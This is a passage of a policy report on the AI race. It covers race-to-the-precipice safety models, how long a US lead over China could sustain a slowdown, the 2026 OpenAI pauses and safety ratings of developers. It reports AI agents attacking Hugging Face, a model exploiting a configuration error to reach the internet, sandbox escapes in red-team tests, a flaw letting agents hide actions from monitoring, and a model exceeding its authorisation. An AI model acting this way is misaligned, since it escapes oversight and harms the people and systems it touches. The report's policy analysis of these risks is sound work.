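| UK national supercomputer | £750m | $1.0bn | 8 days |
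| UK Sovereign AI Fund, with October's addition | £560m | $0.8bn | 6 days |
| Australia, existing AI funding cited with the National AI Plan | A$460m | $0.3bn | 2 days |

The comparison is a little unfair, because American developers spend much of their money on serving customers. But even if only a fifth went on research and training, all the money in the gigafactory plan, including the private share, would last just three and a half years at that rate, with one company spending it on one goal.

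### Routes to the lead

Europe, Britain and Australia could pool their resources with other middle powers such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European countries run together. Such a project could have a lot of compute. Europe 2031 projects that all countries except the US and China will together have about 16% of the world's compute in 2031, or nearly 60 gigawatts. If five American developers shared the American total equally, each would have about 50 gigawatts.

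This calculation is very optimistic for the middle powers because it assumes they could use every AI chip on their territory, including those that belong to American companies, and leave none for other customers. The members would also have to agree on a location, a leader and who could use the result, and 18 EU governments have needed extra time just to organise joint purchases of computing time. They could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory from the US, but Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main sources of leverage give it limited influence. The US could retaliate by withholding finished chips.

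A new technical approach would need less cooperation. If Silver is right about language models, much of the American investment in them may be wasted, and a small laboratory with the right idea could get ahead. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, is also pursuing new methods in Paris. But many people with unorthodox ideas are in America. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence to look for approaches beyond current language models, and Jerry Tworek left OpenAI to start Core Automation. A European developer would also have to keep its method secret from better-equipped American rivals, unless AGI needed so little compute that having more hardly helped.

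An American developer could also move abroad, perhaps to escape orders like the one Anthropic received in June. Moving the company would be very hard, because its chips are mostly in the US and the government has shown it will use export controls on models. Researchers can move much more easily, and Mistral and Ineffable both exist because people left American-owned laboratories. A lasting ban on foreigners working with frontier models could push hundreds more to London or Paris. They would bring knowledge that no European government can buy, but not the compute they were used to.

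A long American pause would help China before Europe. Chinese developers are already closer to the frontier than Mistral is, so they would probably reach it before any European company did. For Europe to benefit, China would have to pause too while Europe carried on, and the US would have to keep selling chips to Europe while Europe ignored the pause.

### How likely is each to lead?

The table uses the same three AGI dates and weights as the US estimate in the previous section. Its percentages are rough judgements. They are tiny for the next three years because nobody can build up the necessary compute in that time, and they rise later because there is more time for a new method, a new company or a different policy to make a difference.

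| When AGI arrives | Weight | EU leads | UK leads | Australia leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In about 3 years | 50% | 0.2% | 0.3% | Almost 0% |
| In about 10 years | 35% | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| In about 24 years | 15% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Weighted average | | About 1.5% | About 1.5% | About 0.2% |

A joint project might add another percentage point, bringing the total to about 4%. Anyone who thinks AGI needs a completely new approach should give a higher estimate, especially for Britain.

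These figures count Google DeepMind as American. If it counts as British, the Metaculus forecast for Alphabet implies that Britain's chance rises from under 2% to perhaps 30%. No British government programme could change Britain's chance by nearly as much as this choice of definition. The American label is more accurate for most purposes, because Alphabet controls the chips and the money, but the British government still has some power over a laboratory in London.

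## Does a longer lead make the leading developer more careful?

A longer lead gives a developer more time to be careful, but whether it uses that time depends largely on how much its rivals fear losing and how close behind other companies in its own country are. Racing to build the lead can also use up more time than the lead provides.

### The case for a long lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a long lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to take over AI research, and thinks they could then go from roughly human-level to far beyond it within months. During that time, the leading developer might have to pause for six months to make sure it could still control its models, or move much of its compute from capability research to safety research. Aschenbrenner thinks a developer with a two-year lead could use part of it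 this way, while one with a two-month lead would almost certainly race on for fear of China.

He doubts that a treaty could achieve the same result, since a country that secretly broke it might win within months. Instead, he wants the US to offer China a deal once an American victory is clear. China would accept safety rules in return for access to AI's peaceful benefits and a US promise not to interfere in its affairs.

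Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the US has tightened export controls and acted against distillation, and its models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the US has left the loopholes open and China is only a few months behind. Like Negele and colleagues, Anthropic expects testing to suffer in such a close race, and it thinks governments might avoid regulating companies for fear of falling behind. It also thinks the US would have a better chance of working with China on safety if the US were far ahead.

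However, Anthropic's scenario with the long lead doesn't include any American company slowing down. Governments use the extra time to set rules, American models spread through the world economy, and the lead keeps growing. If the lead keeps growing, developers are evidently not giving up much of it for safety.

### What racing for a lead costs

Suppose that without a race the US would build AGI in eight years. With an all-out effort, it would build it in five, two years ahead of China. If the government made developers spend that whole lead on safety, the world would have seven years to prepare instead of eight.

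*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar argument. It uses a simple model by Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI is less capable than the most capable AI it knows how to handle. Safety research raises that limit, but a developer close to it has to hold back, which is harder in a race. Racing also shortens the time each generation of AI has to help make the next one safe. If a generation lasts four months instead of 12, its models do a third as much safety research, unless the developer assigns three times as many models to that research.

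*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and takes resources away from safety research. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they think falling behind would be worse.

Aschenbrenner could reply that safety researchers may learn more from six months with a nearly superhuman model than from several years with today's models. Two extra years late in development could therefore be more useful than three early on.

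How a country gets its lead also matters, because it can either speed up its own developers or slow down everyone else's. Export controls and defences against distillation mostly slow China down, so they can lengthen the American lead without bringing AGI any closer. The argument about lost time is therefore much stronger against a crash programme to build AGI than against the chip controls that Anthropic recommends.

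### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

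Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards rivals. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its closest follower by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The follower would then get about *s* − Δ, because that is the probability that its AI would be safe. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. So it has no reason to overtake as long as

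s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

Safety can't be higher than 1, so the leader chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues get the same result. Full safety lowers a team's score by one point, so a lead of 0.4 offsets 40% of that loss. The table shows the risk of disaster, 1 − *s*, for different leads and levels of enmity.

| Lead (Δ) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
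| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the lead reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the enmity. Only the follower's enmity counts, because the follower decides whether to cut corners and overtake. China's fear of an American victory therefore limits how careful an American leader can be. If a campaign for American dominance lengthened the lead from 0.4 to 0.6 but also raised Chinese enmity from 0.6 to 1, the risk would rise from 33% to 40%.

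To convert the model's leads into months, suppose full safety would take 20 months of extra work (nobody knows the real number). A lead of eight months, CAISI's estimate of the present gap, is then 0.4, and the risk at maximum enmity is 60%. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would reduce the risk to between 40% and zero. If researchers could do the same safety work in ten months, the same eight-month lead would be 0.8, and the risk would fall to 20%.

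### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ to find the average risk. A high µ means ability matters more than cutting corners. With *n* teams, the average gap between the two most capable teams is µ/(*n* + 1), so the race is usually closer when there are more teams.

They also vary what the teams know. These are some results from their formulas:

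| Teams | µ | e | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, except that a larger field can be slightly safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. The race is safest when teams know nothing about capability, because a team can't react to a close rival it doesn't know about.

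That last result depends on the best score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one state's performance is better by *k*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

where *m* is how decisive the race is. With *k* = 0.4, the stronger state wins 60% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a larger increase in the chance of winning. Unless the race is very decisive, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Some discover that they are far apart and compete less, which outweighs the danger from those who discover that they are close.

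A developer can't take reassurance from a lead it doesn't know it has. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which put speed ahead of safety partly because the Americans didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. AI developers have a similar problem with their rivals' unreleased systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by assuming that rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay.

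### A follower may gamble

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe drop this assumption in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), where either state can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait to understand it better. If the states are bitter enemies and the follower is fairly capable, the follower risks deploying early. It would be more careful if it caught up, so a close race is safer here than a moderate lead. If the states are less hostile or the follower is weak, the follower waits, and its catching up would make the race more dangerous.

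A simplified example shows why both hostility and capability matter. Suppose a follower is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing without causing one. If a disaster counts as a harm of 1 and losing as a harm of *e*, which rises with hostility, the expected harm is *e* from waiting and 0.1 + 0.6*e* from deploying. The follower should therefore deploy if *e* is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 2%, with the same chance of disaster, it should deploy only if *e* were above 0.83.

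In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants tended to develop less safely when they fell behind. The evidence is weak, however. The race was short and simple, each participant's risks affected only that participant, and the researchers found the effect in analyses they hadn't planned in advance.

A moderate American lead of six to 12 months might make American developers more careful but Chinese developers more reckless. A much longer lead would be safer if China concluded that it couldn't win. A shortage of chips in China might also help, because a developer that could run only a few copies of its AGI would gain less from deploying it early.

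The deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China may also depend on the size of the lead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is within a certain range.

### Why a bigger danger might not slow the race

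Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the threat of an enormous disaster may not make countries wait. Suppose AGI is worth *V* to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. It costs *I* to deploy and is safe with probability π, and a disaster costs each country *D*. Going first is then worth

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and coming second is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The cost of disaster is the same in both, so it cancels out, and each country prefers to go first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

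For example, if *V* is 100, π is 50%, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200, going first is worth −60 and coming second is worth −100. Both countries therefore rush to deploy an AGI that they expect to make them worse off. If *D* rises to 2,000, the values fall to −960 and −1,000, but going first is still better by 40. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries deploy despite an expected loss.

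The incentive is even stronger if a country thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it believes its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, preventing the rival from going first is worth an extra 20 when *D* is 200, and an extra 200 when *D* is 2,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Anthropic argues for an American lead partly because it considers Chinese developers less careful. Anthropic may be right, but if Chinese developers believe the same about Americans, both sides will race harder.

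Tan's calculation compares going first with coming second at the same moment. It leaves out the option of nobody deploying for another year while researchers make the AGI safer. A secure lead makes this possible. If the leader knows its rival can't deploy for a year, and a year of research would raise π from 50% to 90%, waiting is worth 90 − 20 − 10 = 60 instead of −60. Tan agrees that reliable evidence of a long lead would let the leader put safety first, but warns that a follower who learns the leader is nearly finished might rush out an unsafe AGI in self-defence.

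Other economists find that danger can deter firms from racing. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

Sharing the winner's profits could make the race safer without lengthening the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a promise that the winner will give a share of its enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and developers value donated money 80% as much as money they keep. Effective enmity then falls from its maximum of 1 to 0.56, and with a lead of 0.4 the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. But a country with AGI might be powerful enough to break its promise, and China may care more about American military power than about lost profits.

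### Does safety always cost speed?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) slows the growth of capability, rival countries will cut it to the bare minimum. But in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, a commenter responding to Armstrong's model pointed out that developers have to make AI safe in some respects for it to be effective in the real world. For example, few customers will pay for an AI agent that deletes their files or ignores their instructions.

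Suppose a developer can reach 30% of full safety without slowing down. A follower gains nothing by skipping that part, so the leader can use its whole lead for the rest. With a lead of 0.4 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 30%.

Customers mostly reward developers for preventing frequent and visible failures. They are much less likely to notice if a developer spends three months checking whether its model would deceive people once it was powerful enough to get away with it. Those checks could prevent the worst disasters, but they probably slow the developer down.

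Making a model safer can also tempt its developer to take more risks, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe point out. If a safeguard cuts a released model's chance of causing a disaster from 20% to 10%, and the developer therefore releases a model it would otherwise have withheld, the risk rises from zero to 10%.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

In Armstrong's model, the leader uses its lead to improve safety because it gains nothing from winning by a larger margin. A real developer could use six spare months to win customers, raise money or get further ahead, and its government might want to use them to build weapons. Aschenbrenner himself thinks a lead of one to three years could give a country a decisive military advantage, which is a strong reason not to give up half of it for safety.

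The Manhattan Project suggests that a country won't necessarily slow down when its main rival drops out. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The scientists found that this was very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues still worried until the first bomb test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The US was still at war with Japan, though, so it had other reasons to hurry.

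### Rivals in the same country

The lead in Armstrong's formula is the gap between the two best developers, wherever they are based. Suppose an American company is eight months ahead of its best Chinese rival and two months ahead of another American company. If full safety takes 20 months, these leads are 0.4 and 0.1 of the time needed. The Chinese company has an enmity of 1, which limits the leader's safety to 0.4. The American rival minds losing only a quarter as much, so its enmity is 0.25 and it limits the leader's safety to 0.1/0.25, which is also 0.4.

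Now suppose export controls lengthen the lead over China to 24 months. The Chinese rival no longer limits the leader's safety, but the American one still limits it to 0.4, so the risk of disaster stays at 60%. Even Anthropic's optimistic scenario has several American companies at the frontier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) also finds that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

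The American government could fix this by requiring all the country's frontier developers to do the same safety work, so that none could get ahead by skipping it. It wouldn't need China's agreement as long as the work took less time than the American lead.

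## Can the leading country slow down without being overtaken?

The United States could probably give up about a year of progress before China caught up, because Chinese developers rely so much on American models that they would slow down too. That estimate could be badly wrong if AI starts to speed up AI research. In 2026, American developers paused only for a few weeks at a time, after their own models had misbehaved, and President Trump rejected calls for anything longer.

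### The pauses of 2026

On August 18, a month after a swarm of its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The halt covered the training that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

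The second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause was broader, covering training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Customers seem to have kept their access, since OpenAI described only training and internal use as resuming.

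OpenAI spent the time on security. It told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1 without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed other weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

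OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A month later, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) still described the release as cancelled.

Anthropic did less. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

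OpenAI's two pauses total about 25 days, or an eighth of a six-and-a-half-month lead. The US doesn't seem to have lost any of its lead over China as a result. In November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 18 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. But the pauses are weak evidence about a national slowdown, because Anthropic kept advancing while OpenAI was paused.

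### A promise that depends on the lead

Anthropic used to promise to stop developing more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

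The change is understandable if Anthropic thinks its competitors are less careful, since stopping alone would let them take the lead. But it weakens the promise most in a close race, when developers are most tempted to rush their testing. The competitor can also be American, so even a long US lead over China wouldn't oblige Anthropic to pause if OpenAI was close behind.

### Amodei's plan

Earlier in the year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted fairly conventional regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI models to aircraft and proposed mandatory third-party testing, with government power to block dangerous releases. He thought tougher measures might become necessary but didn't want to call for them before the evidence supported them.

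By September 12, Amodei had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons: AI had begun to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei wants companies to keep training models but raise their capabilities more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He opposed a slowdown in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study, whereas they can learn much more from today's models.

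His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside experts get the same kind of access as employees and check that a company follows its safety commitments. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its rivals do.
- **Coordination between democracies:** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They could limit training compute, for example, or the use of AI to improve AI.
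- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei says that even if democracies coordinate, Chinese projects will pull ahead once American companies slow down by more than their lead over China. He also wants stricter export controls, better security and action against distillation, to make that lead as large as possible.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but the US and Chinese governments did not. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump replied, "whoever wins AI wins". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had already made the usual case against slowing down.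 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the US was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

### How long would the lead last?

Amodei and Sacks both assume that China would keep its pace if America slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models and methods to copy.

A simple illustration shows how much this matters. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *r* the speed of American progress as a fraction of normal, and *d* the share of Chinese progress that depends on the US. Normally, both countries make one month of progress every month, so the lead stays the same. If the US slows down, the dependent part of Chinese progress slows by the same proportion and the rest continues as before. China's speed is then

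(1 − d) + dr.

Subtracting the American speed, *r*, gives the amount by which the lead shrinks every month:

(1 − d) + dr − r = (1 − r)(1 − d).

The lead therefore lasts

T = L / ((1 − r)(1 − d)) months.

The table shows the results for a lead of 6.5 months, the estimate that 80,000 Hours uses.

| American speed | China is independent (d = 0) | A quarter depends on the US (d = 0.25) | Half depends on the US (d = 0.5) |
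|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6.5 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| Half speed | 13 months | 17 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 26 months | 35 months | 52 months |

A gentle slowdown lasts longer than a full stop, but it doesn't buy more time for safety. At half speed for 26 months, American developers make 13 months of progress, so they reach each level of capability up to 13 months later than they otherwise would. A full stop for 13 months delays them by the same amount. In general, the most time a slowdown can gain is

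(1 − r)T = L / (1 − d).

If China's progress is completely independent of the US, the longest the US can delay without being overtaken equals its lead, as Amodei says. If half of China's progress depends on the US (*d* = 0.5), the US can delay for twice its lead. That would give Amodei the extra year he wants but not the second one. A two-year delay at the same *d* would require a 12-month lead.

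These calculations assume the US uses up its whole lead. If it wanted to stay at least three months ahead, it could gain only seven months when *d* is 0.5.

### Is half a reasonable guess?

Nobody has measured *d* directly. The best evidence is the estimate that China would be about 13 months behind, instead of six and a half, if it couldn't learn from the US. If American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers would have less and less left to copy as they caught up, and they would have to do the whole 13 months of work themselves. This is the same result as setting *d* at 0.5.

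Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, gives a similar figure in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. He thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. But the estimates of 13 months rest largely on differences in compute and a few experiments with distillation, so the similarity between the figures shouldn't inspire much confidence.

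The size of the lead is also uncertain. With *d* at 0.5, a three-month lead would allow a six-month delay, and a nine-month lead would allow an 18-month delay. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the public estimates to account for unreleased American models.

### What if AI speeds up AI research?

The formula's most serious omission is AI that helps to build better AI. Suppose the US is going at half speed and *d* is 0.5, so the lead should last 26 months. If Chinese developers then automate enough of their research to double the speed of the independent part of their progress, the lead lasts less than nine months, so a slowdown that looked safe when it began could become dangerous quite suddenly.

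Parrack thinks automated research would favour the US, because automated researchers run on chips. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that if both companies had equally capable models, this advantage would let the American one do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could slow to roughly half its full speed and still keep pace with China.

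Parrack's argument is much stronger for a moderate slowdown than for a full stop. It also depends on export controls working and on China continuing to divide its chips among many companies. He considers what would happen if either assumption failed, and calls his analysis preliminary.

Even if Chinese models caught up, the US could run about nine times as many copies, for work or for defence against cyberattacks. Parrack therefore thinks the lead in compute matters more than the lead in model quality. This is reassuring if the two countries' models are about equal, but less so if a Chinese model becomes far better than any American one, because nine copies of a weaker model may not be able to stop an attack by one copy of a much stronger one.

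### Other things the formula leaves out

The speed *r* differs from the share of chips that developers use for research. ChinaTalk points out that each improvement in capability requires multiplying compute, so giving up chips sets developers back less than it seems. The Institute for Progress thinks the American advantage in compute, which it puts at about sixteenfold, gives the US a lead of 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three months. If this relationship holds, American developers who permanently halved their research compute would lose about three months of their lead once, rather than half of their progress every month.

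*d* is not constant either. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If distillation and other copying stopped entirely, the American lead might eventually grow to 13 months, but China's remaining progress would be independent, so the formula would still allow a slowdown of 13 months. Defences against copying therefore make the lead more visible but don't necessarily allow a longer slowdown. Chip controls can do more, because they slow China's independent progress.

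Blocking Chinese developers from copying models could even backfire if it pushes them to do more original research. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly said that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and was unlikely to let ByteDance surpass Claude.

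AI models could be stolen whether or not the leading country slows down. Parrack notes that American companies aren't on course to protect their models from a determined state. A slowdown would give them time to improve their security, but it would also give spies more time to steal a model while it was still at the frontier.

### Delaying releases instead

The US could also let companies keep developing models but require them to wait longer before release. ChinaTalk supposes that China gains about six months of progress by following the US. If American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries might barely change.

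This would give companies more time to test for misuse before the public got access. But it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside companies, where the July attack began. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Delays might even make such incidents more dangerous, because companies would be using more powerful models internally while outsiders had only weaker ones for defense.

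### How large a lead is enough?

The American government may never think its lead is large enough to justify slowing down. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard repeatedly that stricter controls on China would make the US more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the government implicitly treats a larger lead as always better.

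Qian thinks officials keep finding new reasons to worry because they count every Chinese advantage as progress towards winning the AI race. For example, China's surveillance footage wouldn't help it much during a slowdown of a year or so, though some people believe the surveillance system gives Chinese developers a decisive advantage in data. Developers now rely much more on specialised training data, and Chinese companies still buy some of theirs from abroad. Qian cites an estimate that training on raw data fell from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026.

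Conversations on one trip don't prove that Washington will never be satisfied, but events in November fit Qian's argument. While reports suggested that China was falling further behind, Trump was still opposing anything that might "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI.)

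A government would be less likely to panic about losing its lead if it set thresholds in advance. It might require developers to slow down while the lead was above six months and let them speed up if it fell below three. It shouldn't act on a single measurement, though, because one big Chinese launch could then end the slowdown unnecessarily.

### Getting American companies to slow down together

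If the US can slow down for a year without being overtaken, it can start without China's agreement. But its own companies would have to act together, and competition law makes that difficult.

The Sherman Act, America's main competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their models more slowly could fall into this category, and if it did, their safety reasons probably wouldn't be a defense. For other agreements, a court weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Companies would therefore face less legal risk if they shared safety research but set their own timetables. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection for joint research, but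 a slowdown would need more than that.

Amodei wants the government to mediate or to waive the competition rules. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They have reason to be suspicious, because companies that agree to slow down could also use their meetings to limit competition, and the current leaders would benefit most from a rule that kept every company in its current position.

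A law would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey the same rule don't have to agree with each other. Amodei says the most effective way to slow down is to regulate every frontier company in the US, including those that won't cooperate voluntarily. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that expensive rules would crush new companies. Congress could reduce that risk by applying the rules only above a high compute threshold, as Amodei's earlier proposal for mandatory testing does. A start-up with a few thousand chips is unlikely to build AGI soon, so there is little reason to slow it down.

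The magazine's doubts about the evaluators are harder to answer. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to accuse its client of cheating. The government could choose the evaluators itself and pay them from a fee on companies.

Some politicians want to go much further. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a pause would soon last longer than the American lead unless China joined it.

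### Negotiating with China

Amodei describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. One intermediate level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares this to the SALT agreements, in which the US and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles.

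The newspaper points out a serious weakness in the comparison. Satellites could count missiles, but from the outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside, and each country would worry that they were spies. An agreement on the total number of chips would be easier to check than one on how companies use them.

Slowing down first could also tempt China to speed up. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. In that model, greater fear of a catastrophe makes the follower stop sprinting, but cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. If this is right, showing Chinese officials convincing evidence of American accidents might do more to bring about a joint slowdown than further export controls.

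The two governments now have a place to share such evidence. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On November 11, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced its launch. According to Sputnik, the governments are setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and Bessent expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

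Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement, so it would be hard to hold either government to it.

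Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced any limit on the pace of development. The incident channel is the most useful result so far, but only if both governments use it. After an attack like the one in July, the American government would have to tell its main rival that an American company had lost control of its models, and the Chinese government would have to believe the warning wasn't a trick to slow China down.

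## Do developers' safety practices depend on their country?

The best-rated American developers publish much more evidence of safety work than any Chinese developer. But one American company is among the worst rated, and in a test of how AI agents behave, American and Chinese models did about equally badly on average. The evidence is therefore mixed for the claim that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, which is part of the case for an American lead.

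### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, one of them in Beijing, graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

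| Developer | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US (London) | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D−) | F | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D−) | F | D− | C− | F |
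| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | US | 0.65 (F) | D− | D | F | F |
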